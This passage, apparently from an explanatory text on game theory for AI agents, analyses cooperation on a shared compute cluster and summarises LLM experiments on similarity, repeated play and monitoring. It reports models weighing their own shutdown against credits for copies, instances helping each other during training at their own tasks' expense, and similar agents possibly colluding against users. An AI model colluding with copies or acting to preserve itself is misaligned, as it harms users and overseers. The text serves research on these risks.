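Cooperation is still not guaranteed, because two policies that always defect are also in equilibrium, and learning tends to reach that equilibrium. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, in which full cooperation scores −1 and mutual defection −5. When each network learned only the best reply to the other, all 26 runs ended close to mutual defection. When the researchers first trained the networks to do well against copies of themselves and against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs settled on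 partial cooperation, and the average score was about −2.8. The scheme also requires someone to measure the difference honestly, which may be the hardest part in practice.

### What models do with a similarity score

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models respond to a similarity score in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026). They gave nine models a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a score from 0 to 100 per cent for how similar the model was to the other player. Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. With a score, six of the nine always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 per cent when the score was 80 per cent, and it never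 cooperated at higher scores.

The models' written reasoning suggests that concern for the other player had little to do with this. They nearly always cited their own payoff and seldom the total. As the score rose, they argued more often that a similar player would reach the same conclusion. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not control, as Lewis would have recommended.

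Kundu and colleagues describe the pattern with a number *b*, the chance that the other player follows if one changes one's own choice. If both players are defecting, switching to cooperation gives an expected payoff of 2*b*, compared with 1 for continuing to defect. If both are cooperating, switching to defection gives 3 − 2*b*, compared with 2 for continuing to cooperate. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff in both cases when *b* is above one half. This agrees with the earlier threshold of three quarters, because a player that follows half the time and otherwise tosses a coin matches three quarters of the time. The threshold for *w* is also one half, because in both cases an agent that holds back gives up 1 to provide a benefit of 2, which it either values in part or expects to get back in part.

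The models were much worse at judging whether a similarity score meant anything. In some trials the researchers told them that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Only two of the five models tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B, treated such scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. The effect of scores based on real behaviour depended on the task. When the score measured agreement on a very hard exam, it was low and the models defected, for an average payoff of 1.02, compared with 1.73 when it measured agreement on moral dilemmas. Models that read each other's answers and reasoning usually rated themselves as highly similar, even on the exam, where their answers often differed.

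A false score could therefore lead an agent to cooperate with a partner that will exploit it. Accurate scores could let similar agents collude against users or third parties, a risk Kundu and colleagues also raise.

### Continuations, forks and strangers

Similar agents could also cooperate because they care about each other, and behaviour alone rarely shows which explanation is right. Perrault and Wilder designed an experiment to distinguish the two explanations in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026). They cite reports that instances of one developer's models have helped each other during training, sometimes at the expense of their own tasks.

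Each model was told that it was one of many instances on a platform where tasks earn credits worth about a dollar each. An instance loses ten credits every round and is shut down if its balance falls below zero. The model then chose between two packages of work, each of which set the tasks and earnings for it and another instance. Some choices traded its own credits against the other's. In others, the model could accept its own shutdown so that the other instance got 10,000 credits, or let the other be shut down in exchange for 100 credits of its own. In the last set, the pay was equal, but the model could give up work it preferred so that the other instance got more of the work that instance preferred.

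The researchers varied how they described the other instance. Sometimes they called it the model's "own continuation" or "a fork" and added that it had the same weights and context, including the present choice. Other times they described it as an instance with a different history or as a different model, sometimes one with similar goals, similar capabilities or a habit of spending its credits on video games. Choices were private in the baseline and visible to future partners in a second setting. A third setting described a training evaluation that rewarded each model for its own credits, averaged over many episodes.

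GPT-5.6 Sol valued a credit for its continuation, its fork or a model with similar goals as highly as a credit for itself (a *w* of 1 in the running example), and valued credits for others less. But it usually accepted its own shutdown only for a continuation, and almost never for a fork. It was quite willing to let its continuation shut down for 100 credits, as if only their combined credits mattered. When choices were public, it gave more credits and preferred tasks to others but was no more willing to accept shutdown. In the training evaluation it became much more selfish, even though cooperating with predictable copies would have been especially useful there.

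GLM 5.3 behaved broadly the same way, except that it put some value on keeping every kind of partner running. Claude Fable 5.1 behaved very differently. In the baseline, it valued nearly every partner's credits as highly as its own, accepted its own shutdown for their benefit and refused to let them shut down. The main exception was the model that played video games. Making choices public hardly changed its behaviour. It favoured copies only in the training evaluation, where it valued their credits above those of other models. It also became more willing there to let a copy shut down for credits, which makes sense if the aim is to maximise the copies' total earnings.

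The continuation and the fork have the same weights and the same history, so they should be equally useful to Sol and equally easy for it to predict. Sol's different treatment of them therefore can't come from self-interested calculation about a partner. Perrault and Wilder infer that Sol cares more about instances that seem closer to it. But their design does not rule out that Sol regards the continuation as its own future, in which case it could make the same choices out of pure self-interest. Sol may also be reacting to the everyday associations of the words "continuation" and "fork".

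Making choices public is a cleaner way to test how reputation affects a model's behavior, because the description of the partner stays the same. Comparing how a model treats a partner with the same weights and one with different weights is less informative, because the model may expect a copy to have similar goals and may also find it easier to predict and care about it more. Equal treatment doesn't rule out concern for others, since the model may care about both partners equally.

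The baseline choices are also weak evidence on whether models cooperate because they expect copies to choose alike, since the other instance never faces the allocation question and so makes no choice to match. These choices measure something closer to *w*, whereas the similarity scores of Kundu and colleagues mainly bear on *b*, and a model could score high on one and low on the other.

It is also uncertain how far the results extend to real deployments. The instances on this platform had no principal and earned credits for themselves, whereas Nadia's agent is supposed to finish Nadia's jobs. GLM 5.3 mentioned that the situation might be a test or simulation in 19 per cent of a sample of baseline responses. Perrault and Wilder think current models' behaviour depends too much on framing for results like these to predict much elsewhere, and they offer the study mainly as a method for studying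 later models.

### When choosing alike does harm

Similarity between agents can help or hurt, depending on the game. In the cluster's Prisoner's Dilemma, perfect copies that always make the same choice get 2 each instead of 1. In the congestion game with two identical servers, where each agent does better on a server of its own, the same copies would always choose the same server and get 1 each. Two agents that chose by separate coin tosses would average 1.5 each.

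Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) measured this loss in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. In their main test, nine agents each have one job left and one chance to submit it. Server A has just recovered from a failure and has places for six jobs, and server B has places for two. All nine agents see the same record showing that A works again. If seven choose A and two choose B, eight jobs finish, but if all nine choose A, only six finish and B is unused. All nine choosing A isn't an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to B would be certain of a place, while at A it has six chances in nine.

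Four of the five models tested (GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5) nevertheless sent all or almost all of their jobs to A. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent most of its jobs to the smaller server, which was worse. The agents could not see one another's choices, so they were not copying each other. The same prompt gave each copy the same probability of choosing A, and for most models that probability was close to 0 or 1. Nine agents that each chose A independently with a probability of 0.74 would have finished 7.4 jobs on average.

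The researchers then added a number to each agent's prompt, without saying what it was for. Sometimes all nine agents in a group got the same number, and sometimes each got a different one. The average number of jobs finished, out of a possible eight, was:

| | No number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
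| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7 and usually chose B when it was higher, so giving the copies different numbers spread them out. When the copies in a group shared one number, they moved together, sometimes to the server with only two places. Across all groups, Sol chose A about equally often in both cases (160 and 158 times out of 216), so testing single agents would not have revealed the difference. Haiku ignored the numbers until the researchers added a rule that assigned each number to a server. It then followed the rule exactly, and its groups finished about 7.5 jobs. Telling Haiku or Luna that nine agents were competing did not fix the problem.

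Crowding causes losses only when demand exceeds the popular server's capacity. When Ezaki and colleagues reduced the number of jobs to six, or gave the agents a second chance to submit, Haiku still sent every job to A but lost nothing.

In an earlier experiment, the same researchers found that trying to anticipate others can make crowding worse. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), fifty copies of GPT-5.4 mini each chose between two roads every day for sixty days. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on the chosen road, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. The average rose to 95 minutes when the message also warned that many drivers were expected to see it and switch to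 that road.

About 96 per cent of the agents ended up on the same road. In explaining their choice, they usually said that others would switch, and since each agent avoided the emptier road for that reason, hardly any switched. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, a driver on the crowded road took 95 minutes and could have cut that to 26 by moving alone. The pattern persisted when the researchers extended the runs to a hundred days.

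The effect varied by model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason first cut its average with the warning to between 70 and 75 minutes. But GPT-6 Luna at its default reasoning setting crowded one road even without the warning, so more reasoning does not reliably prevent crowding. Every prompt also told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to second-guess one another.

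People given the same messages stayed close to an even split. Trips averaged about 62 minutes in six groups of twenty under the tip and the warning, and about the same in six more groups that saw only the previous day's travel times. Some people consistently took the recommended road and others consistently avoided it, whereas nearly all the agents avoided it. These differences between people may explain the even split, but the experiment did not isolate that cause. The human groups also played at a different time from the agents, and for money.

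In mixed groups, people learned to use the road that the agents avoided. With fifteen agents and five people, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80. If the agents had been driving for users, those users would have suffered most of the delay caused by the agents' similarity.

Giving agents different information helped here too. In groups of twenty agents, Ezaki and colleagues warned some and gave the rest only the previous day's travel times. Trips took 71 minutes when none received the warning, 65 when five did and 95 when all twenty did. Making agents more alike so that they cooperate over a shared budget may therefore make them worse at dividing up servers, unless they also get different inputs or roles.

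## Repeated play with the same partners

Nadia and Omar will probably share the cluster again tomorrow, so an agent that grabs compute tonight may lose out later. How much that matters depends on the continuation probability δ, the chance that another night follows. The expected number of nights together is 1/(1 − δ), so two agents starting out at δ = 0.8 can expect five. If the players also care less about later payoffs, δ includes that discount. For example, if there is a 90 per cent chance of another night and a job finished then is worth 90 per cent as much as one finished now, δ is 0.81.

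### How likely the next round must be

The harshest answer to a defection is grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until someone defects and defecting ever after. If both agents use it, each gets R every night, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that grabs instead gets T tonight and P on every later night, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

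Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the cluster example, the threshold for this equilibrium is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or one half. At δ = 0.4, holding back yields 3.33 and grabbing yields 3.67, so the threat is too weak to deter grabbing. At δ = 0.6, the threat is strong enough, because holding back yields 5 and grabbing yields 4.5.

A milder strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. An agent facing it can grab one night, hold back the next while its partner retaliates, and then grab again. On the cluster, this alternation earns 3 and 0 by turns and beats steady cooperation only when δ is below one half. Tit-for-tat therefore requires no more patience from the agents than grim trigger does, but only because of the cluster's particular payoffs. For the common textbook payoffs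 of 5, 3, 1 and 0, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a threshold of one half for grim trigger and two thirds for tit-for-tat. The tit-for-tat threshold is higher because a punishment that lasts one round deters less than a permanent one. Grim trigger's punishment can be too severe, since a single misread log would end cooperation for good.

Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod described in 1980. Fourteen game theorists submitted strategies for the first, a Prisoner's Dilemma of fixed length. The second drew 62 entries, and its games continued after each round with probability δ = 0.99654, for an average of 289 rounds. Tit-for-tat won both. It can't outscore its partner in a match, because it never defects more often than the partner does. It won by doing fairly well with almost everybody,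 so its success depended on who else had entered. In a field of unconditional defectors, it would have come last by a small margin.

The same derivation works for the public goods game. Let *m* = *r*/N be the share of its own unit that a contributor gets back. If everyone contributes, each player gets *r* a round. A player that keeps its unit gets 1 + *r* − *m* once, and then 1 in every later round because nobody contributes any more. Contributing is at least as good if *r*/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + *r* − *m* + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to

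δ ≥ (1 − *m*)/(*r* − *m*).

Whether a larger group needs more patience depends on what stays fixed as it grows:

| Number of players | Threshold if *r* stays at 1.5 | Threshold if *m* stays at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.01 |

If *r* is fixed, a contributor gets back less of the unit it contributes as the group grows. If *m* is fixed, as it may be for a clean dataset, a free-rider could lose everyone else's contributions, so even a slight chance of another round deters it. This assumes that all the others notice the free-riding and stop contributing.

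Substituting *r*/N for *m* turns the threshold into (N − *r*)/(*r*(N − 1)). In a one-shot game, an agent prefers to contribute when the weight *w* it puts on other players' payoffs exceeds this value. Selfish agents with a δ of 0.7 can therefore sustain contributions through repeated play in the same public goods games in which agents with a *w* of 0.7 would contribute in a single round.

### Deadlines and retired models

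Suppose that Nadia's project ends on the thirtieth night and both agents know it. On that night there are no later rounds to influence, so both grab, as in the one-shot game. Both can foresee this on the twenty-ninth night, and since restraint then wouldn't change what happens on the thirtieth, they grab then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier night, back to the first. This argument, called backward induction, rules out cooperation between self-interested players who know which round is the last, however distant it is, provided that each also expects the other to reason this way.

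An uncertain ending does not always help. If the project may stop on any night but can't run past the thirtieth, both agents would grab on the thirtieth if they got there, so by the same backward reasoning as before, they would grab on every earlier night too. Cooperation needs a high enough chance of another round each time the agents choose. A task deadline that both agents know rules that out in the last round, although either agent might still gain by cooperating for a while if it thinks the other may be a reciprocator.

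Retiring a model ends a repeated relationship only if the replacement does not act on the record of past conduct. Suppose Nadia and Omar have a 95 per cent chance of sharing the cluster again tomorrow, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the provider will replace their model tonight. If the new model starts without any record of past conduct, a threat made today has a 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 chance of still applying tomorrow. If the new model inherits the log and acts on it, that chance, δ, stays at 0.95. If the retirement date is announced and the new model inherits no record, the players know which round is the last.

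Even with the log, a successor may play very differently. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) compared 25 models from seven developers. Cooperation fell from 50 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 6 per cent with GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8 to 57 per cent over several versions of Google's Gemini Flash. An agent that learned what to expect from one version could be badly wrong about the next.

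Affonso also looked at how models behave when they know which round is last. The models played ten-round games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma, against one another and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in the first round and 57 per cent of the time in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87 per cent of first rounds and in more than half of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3 per cent of the time in every round. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round of such games.

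GPT-5 Nano's play is consistent with backward induction, but a model that ignored the future would play the same way. Gemini 3 Pro's play clearly reflects that nothing follows the tenth round, but it does not apply the same reasoning to the ninth. Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but concedes that it may just not apply backward induction to these choices. The difference matters little to its user, because a partner can exploit it in the last round either way.

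Experimenters can also misjudge the end of the game. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) first scored models against backward induction, but later corrected this because nobody had told the models when play would stop. The models cooperated 89 to 95 per cent of the time through round 15, which can be equilibrium play when the players don't know when the game will end.

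### The folk theorem

A long future makes many outcomes possible besides steady cooperation. The general result is called the folk theorem because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published a proof. James Friedman proved in 1971 that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each of them more than a one-shot equilibrium would. They do this by threatening to return to that equilibrium if anyone deviates. In 1986 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin extended the result to any feasible payoffs above each player's minmax value, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible.

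Garrido-Merchán's conditions are that a finite game repeats forever, every player sees what everyone did in earlier rounds, and all players can observe a random signal, such as a coin toss, to coordinate on. The set of payoffs above the minmax values must also have as many dimensions as there are players, so that the others can punish one player without treating everyone alike. Under these conditions, each combination of payoffs in that set has a threshold below 1, and an equilibrium produces that combination whenever the discount factor δ is above the threshold. In that equilibrium, players still have reason to carry out their threats after someone defects.

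On the cluster the minmax value is 1, because an agent that always grabs can hold the other to that payoff. Any feasible pair of average payoffs that are both above 1 is therefore possible, including unfair ones. Suppose a public draw each evening lets Nadia's agent grab alone on two nights in five, while both agents hold back on the other three. Nadia's agent averages 2.4 and Omar's 1.2. If any deviation triggers permanent grabbing, Omar's agent does best to comply once δ reaches 1/1.2, or about 0.83. Sellers can use the same kind of threat to keep prices high.

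Permanent defection is also an equilibrium. If Omar's agent will grab every night whatever happens, Nadia's agent can do no better than to grab every night too, at any value of δ. Repetition makes cooperation possible for self-interested agents but does not guarantee it.

As Garrido-Merchán points out, a report that agents reached an equilibrium of a repeated dilemma therefore conveys very little. Observed cooperation also depends on what the agents can remember. An agent that begins each night with an empty context can't use grim trigger, because it doesn't know whether anyone has grabbed before. A single stored bit recording this would be enough, so whoever configures the agents' memory helps decide which outcomes they can sustain.

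### A dilemma that becomes a stag hunt

The existence of a bad equilibrium alongside a good one recalls the stag hunt, and the resemblance is exact if each agent chooses between just two plans for the whole run of nights, grim trigger and always grabbing. At δ = 0.8 the total payoffs are:

| | Omar's agent uses grim trigger | Omar's agent always grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's agent uses grim trigger | 10, 10 | 4, 7 |
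| Nadia's agent always grabs | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

An agent facing grim trigger does better by playing grim trigger (10) than by always grabbing (7), but an agent facing constant grabbing does better by always grabbing (5) than by playing grim trigger (4). When δ is below one half, the same table is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. At δ = 0.4, for instance, an agent facing grim trigger gets 3.67 by always grabbing and 3.33 by cooperating.

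Nadia's agent must now judge how likely its partner is to cooperate. Let *p* be the chance that Omar's agent uses grim trigger. At δ = 0.8, grim trigger is worth 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) to Nadia's agent, and always grabbing is worth 7*p* + 5(1 − *p*), so grim trigger is better if *p* is above 25 per cent. For any δ above one half, *p* must be above (1 − δ)/δ, which is 67 per cent at δ = 0.6 and 11 per cent at δ = 0.9.

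Game theorists say that a strategy is risk-dominant in such a game if it is the better choice against a partner equally likely to do either. Grim trigger passes this test if

R/(1 − δ) + S + δP/(1 − δ) ≥ T + P + 2δP/(1 − δ),

where the left side adds up what grim trigger earns against the two kinds of partner and the right side does the same for constant defection. Rearranging gives

δ ≥ 1 − (R − P)/(T − S).

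For the cluster, the risk-dominance threshold is 1 − 1/3, or two thirds. Unlike the equilibrium threshold, it depends on S, because an agent unsure of its partner must consider that it may be the only one to hold back.

Larger groups need far more trust, since one permanent free-rider triggers everyone's punishment. In the public goods game with *r* = 1.5 and δ = 0.9, an agent in a group of three should begin by contributing if it is at least 33 per cent sure that each of the others is not a permanent free-rider, treating their choices as independent. In a group of sixteen, it must be about 90 per cent sure of each. Keeping *m* at 0.5 lowers that only to about 72 per cent, although the equilibrium threshold for δ drops to 0.07. The low thresholds for large groups in the earlier table are therefore misleading unless members have some assurance about one another.

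The philosopher Brian Skyrms, the economist Ken Binmore and the AI researcher Abram Demski have each argued that the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is the wrong model of most cooperation, because most people who deal with each other expect to do so again. Skyrms argues that the prospect of future rounds turns the dilemma into a stag hunt but does not solve it. This holds when δ is high. Two agents that will probably share a cluster for months have little to gain from grabbing, and their problem is whether each can count on the other. But when δ is below one half the dilemma remains, and between one half and two thirds an agent with no idea what its partner will do should still defect. How many shared deployments fall into each range is an empirical question, and a research group's cluster will differ from a marketplace where agents meet once.

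The one-shot game is also worth keeping as the stage game, the game that the players repeat, because both thresholds come from its four payoffs and it describes the final night exactly. In a stag hunt, a hunter who expects the other to go after the stag has no reason to hunt a hare, so nobody needs to keep watch. On the cluster, though, Omar's agent would gain by grabbing on any night when it could do so unnoticed, even if it fully trusted Nadia's. The repeated dilemma therefore requires monitoring as well as trust, and somebody who modelled it simply as a stag hunt might leave the monitoring out.

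### Experiments with people and learning algorithms

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from fifteen papers in which people played Prisoner's Dilemmas for money. The data cover 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. In the repeated games, each person stayed with one partner until a random draw ended the game, and then started another game with someone else. The share of people who cooperated in the first round of a game, in per cent, was:

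| | Below equilibrium threshold | At or above it | Below risk-dominance threshold | At or above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First game | 34 | 51 | 36 | 54 |
| Seventh game | 14 | 49 | 16 | 56 |
| Fifteenth game | 17 | 53 | 20 | 63 |

Both thresholds affect cooperation, and their effect grows with experience, mainly because people stop cooperating where it is unprofitable. Early studies found little effect of δ because they let each person play only one game. When the payoff from defecting is moderately tempting, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases cooperation by 13 percentage points in the first game and 61 in the fifteenth.

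Passing a threshold does not guarantee cooperation, however. Cooperation was risk-dominant in two treatments with δ = 0.875, yet 86 per cent of people cooperated in one and only about a third in the other. The treatments differed mainly in the loss from cooperating alone, which was a third of the gain from mutual cooperation in the first and three and a half times that gain in the second. Dal Bó and Fréchette find high cooperation rates only where cooperating is the better choice even for someone who rather doubts the partner. With payoffs equivalent to those on the cluster and δ = 0.9, an 11 per cent chance of a cooperative partner is enough to make cooperating the better choice, and about 70 per cent of people cooperated at the start of the seventh game.

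People whose previous partner opened with cooperation were also 12 points more likely to open with it against a new one, as one would expect if they were trying to work out how many others cooperate. Most people's choices fit one of three strategies: always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat. Random endings also seem to affect cooperation, apart from any effect of expected length. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó found more cooperation in games with random endings than in fixed-length games of the same expected length, although the survey reports that a later public goods experiment found no such difference in contributions.

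Simple learning programs respond to the same incentives but cooperate less. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied Q-learning, in which a program estimates how much each action is worth in each situation and updates those estimates from the results. It usually takes the action with the higher estimate but sometimes tries one at random. Pairs of programs trained together for up to a billion rounds. The researchers tested three reward levels for mutual cooperation and four values of δ, and compared the programs with people playing the same games.

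People cooperated more than the programs in all twelve combinations, and significantly more in eight. With T, R, P and S equal to 50, 40, 25 and 12 and δ = 0.75, people cooperated about 60 per cent of the time and the programs 0.35 per cent. For these payoffs, the equilibrium threshold is 0.4 and the risk-dominance threshold is 0.61, so δ was high enough to support cooperation by both standards, but the programs still failed to learn it. Programs that experimented much more during training cooperated two to four percentage points more than people at δ = 0.95 with the two higher rewards, but even less than the original programs in several harder games.

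The programs also cooperated differently from people, who mostly used grim trigger and tit-for-tat. Many programs learned to cooperate only if both players had defected in the previous round, so a pair of them alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection and lost the gains from cooperation in half the rounds. When the researchers trained the programs in larger groups with changing partners, that strategy disappeared and grim trigger became common. A strategy learned with a single fixed partner may therefore depend heavily on that partner. These results apply more to agents trained from scratch by trial and error than to language models, which start from very different material, including human writing about reciprocity.

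In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 180 of the 234 participants played seven repeated games with GPT-5.2, and the rest played with one another. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, and δ was 0.8, above both the equilibrium threshold of 0.35 and the risk-dominance threshold of 0.65. A participant choosing between grim trigger and constant defection would expect to do better with grim trigger if they thought the partner more than 27 per cent likely to play it too.

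GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of about 90 per cent or more of its games, but people who could not communicate cooperated in only 49 per cent of rounds. The researchers estimated that 40 per cent of these people always defected. One chat before each game raised cooperation to 84 per cent, and a chat before every round added less than one percentage point. With either form of chat, the estimated share of people who always defected fell to almost zero.

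That result would be expected if the players were in a stag hunt and lacked assurance that their partners would cooperate. Chat may also have worked by making people feel bound by what they had said. They nearly always kept promises to cooperate, but carried out only about half of their threats to punish. When cooperation with GPT-5.2 broke down, the person had almost always defected first. A single conversation may therefore have succeeded partly because GPT-5.2 was an unusually reliable partner.

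### Longer memories and language models

Language models seem less sensitive than people to how long the game will last. In a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, models playing repeated games cooperated about equally often regardless of δ and of how many past rounds they could see.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, extended the visible history much further. Seven open-weight models each played four games against copies of themselves. After every round the game continued with a probability of 0.99, up to a limit of 500 rounds, and the prompt told the agents about this probability and asked them to maximise their long-run reward. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to eighty. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Two of the games show how uneven the effect was (cooperation in per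 cent):

| | Prisoner's Dilemma, 2 rounds visible | Prisoner's Dilemma, 80 rounds | Public goods, 2 rounds | Public goods, 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 | 21 | 44 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 75 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 85 | 75 | 50 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 | 100 | 74 | 53 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 | 100 | 83 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 | 100 | 99 | 98 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

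In the Prisoner's Dilemma, five of the seven models almost always cooperated once they could see at least one past round, which fits the result of Tewolde and colleagues. With no history, their rates ranged from 3 to 54 per cent. Long histories did much more damage in the public goods game, which had three players. This may be partly because an agent there can't withhold its contribution from one free-rider without also hurting the third player, who may then retaliate.

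Liu and colleagues then tested whether the length of the history or its content was responsible. In a trust game with eighty visible rounds, they replaced all but the last two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, and cooperation largely recovered. So the agents were reacting to old defections, not simply getting confused by a long prompt. This reaction isn't necessarily a flaw in their reasoning. A grim-trigger player with a complete record should defect forever after one defection, while a player that sees only two rounds forgives a defection once it is no longer visible. The invented history also gave agents good, though false, reasons to trust their partners.

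Removing the models' written reasoning gives stronger evidence of a flaw. With eighty rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time in one game when it answered directly, but only 7 per cent of the time when it reasoned first. The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on reasoning about the long run from the public goods game, which raised its cooperation with eighty visible rounds by 15 to 79 points across the four games. Since 98 per cent of the training examples ended in a decision to cooperate, the model may partly have learned just to cooperate. All seven models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may handle a long record better. For a shared cluster, the findings are at least a reason to test agents with histories as long as they will have in use, since a ten-night trial would have missed much of this decline.

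### Whether reasoning agents reach an equilibrium

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that certain agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game without being specially trained to. Each agent starts with beliefs about its partners' strategies and updates them by Bayes' rule as it watches them play. It then draws one hypothesis about those strategies at random, in proportion to its current belief, and follows a plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Kang argues that this describes language models better than exact maximisation does, because the models produce their answers by sampling.

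Early on, the random draw can lead an agent to act on a wrong guess. As evidence accumulates, the hypotheses that would call for a different plan lose nearly all their weight, so the draws stop affecting what the agent does. From some round on, each agent's forecasts are nearly right and its plan is nearly the best reply to them. Once this is true of every agent, their future play is close to an approximate equilibrium.

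The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Every agent sees all past actions.
- Each agent considers a finite list of possible strategies, and its partners' true strategies are on it.
- Play eventually reveals which strategy a partner is using, apart from differences that would not affect the best reply.
- The stage game does not belong to a class, including rock-paper-scissors, in which learning and optimising can conflict. The Prisoner's Dilemma is outside that class.

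The third assumption is demanding. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat produce the same moves while two agents cooperate, but the best reply to each can differ, since only tit-for-tat resumes cooperation once a defector cooperates again. Kang's tests with Qwen 3.5-27B used lists of strategies that left out such lookalikes. An agent's strategy may include learning, as long as its learning rules stay fixed. A user who swaps in a new model halfway through changes those rules, and the partner's accumulated evidence may then point to the wrong strategy.

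The theorem also does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Suppose each agent on the cluster initially expects that the other will probably always grab. Each grabs on the first night, sees the other do the same, and becomes more confident in its prediction. Their predictions are accurate and they have reached an equilibrium, but each finishes ten jobs a night when it could have finished twenty. Kang shows that agents that predict only the next move and choose the best immediate reply settle into an equilibrium of the one-shot game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection however high δ is.

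## Changing partners, imperfect records and reputation

Grim trigger works only if each agent can tell when the other has grabbed, and only if the same two agents keep meeting. Neither is certain in practice. If few jobs finish one night, the cause may be a failed machine rather than a grab. In a marketplace for AI services, an agent may never meet the same partner twice.

### Missed defections and false alarms

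Suppose that Nadia's and Omar's agents rely on a shared log that records each grab with probability *q* and never reports one that did not happen. Their own results vary too much from night to night to reveal a grab, so the payoffs in the table are now averages. An agent that grabs once gets 3 tonight. With probability *q* the log exposes it and it gets 1 on every later night, and otherwise it goes on getting 2. Holding back is at least as good if

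2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ[*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 2]/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1/(1 + *q*).

With perfect detection the threshold is one half, as before. If the log detects only one grab in four, the threshold rises to 0.8, so the agents must expect at least five nights together instead of two. An agent that plans to grab every night until the log detects it faces the same threshold, because each undetected grab leaves it in the same position as before.

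False alarms can end cooperation even if neither agent has grabbed. Let *f* be the chance that the log records a grab on a night when both agents held back. With *f* = 0.05, grim trigger ends cooperation after twenty nights on average. At δ = 0.95, two agents that never grab first would get the equivalent of a steady 1.51 a night, so false alarms remove about half the gain from cooperating.

A temporary punishment wastes much less. Suppose that after any alarm both agents grab for K nights and then start afresh. Grabbing gains an agent 1 and raises the chance of a punishment from *f* to *q*. Working through the sums as before, holding back is at least as good if

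1 − δ ≤ δ(1 − δᴷ)(*q* − 2*f*).

With *q* = 0.9, *f* = 0.05 and δ = 0.95, one night of punishment is too short to deter defection but two nights are enough, and the agents then do as well as if they received a steady 1.92 per night. The false-alarm rate *f* counts twice because false alarms make the evidence less reliable and also reduce the value of the cooperation at stake. If *f* is at least half of *q*, no punishment of this kind works, however long it lasts and however patient the agents are.

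Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled temporary punishment in a cartel. The firms agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each sees only the market price, which also falls when demand is weak. Whenever the price drops below an agreed trigger, every firm raises its output to the level it would choose without an agreement, keeps it there for a fixed time, and then restricts it again.

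In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, so weak demand sets off every price war. The firms know this but still go through with the war, because no firm gains by restricting output alone, and because each would have a reason to overproduce if they all ignored low prices. In one numerical example, the price has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week and a war lasts ten weeks, so there is about one war a year. Estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s gave similar figures.

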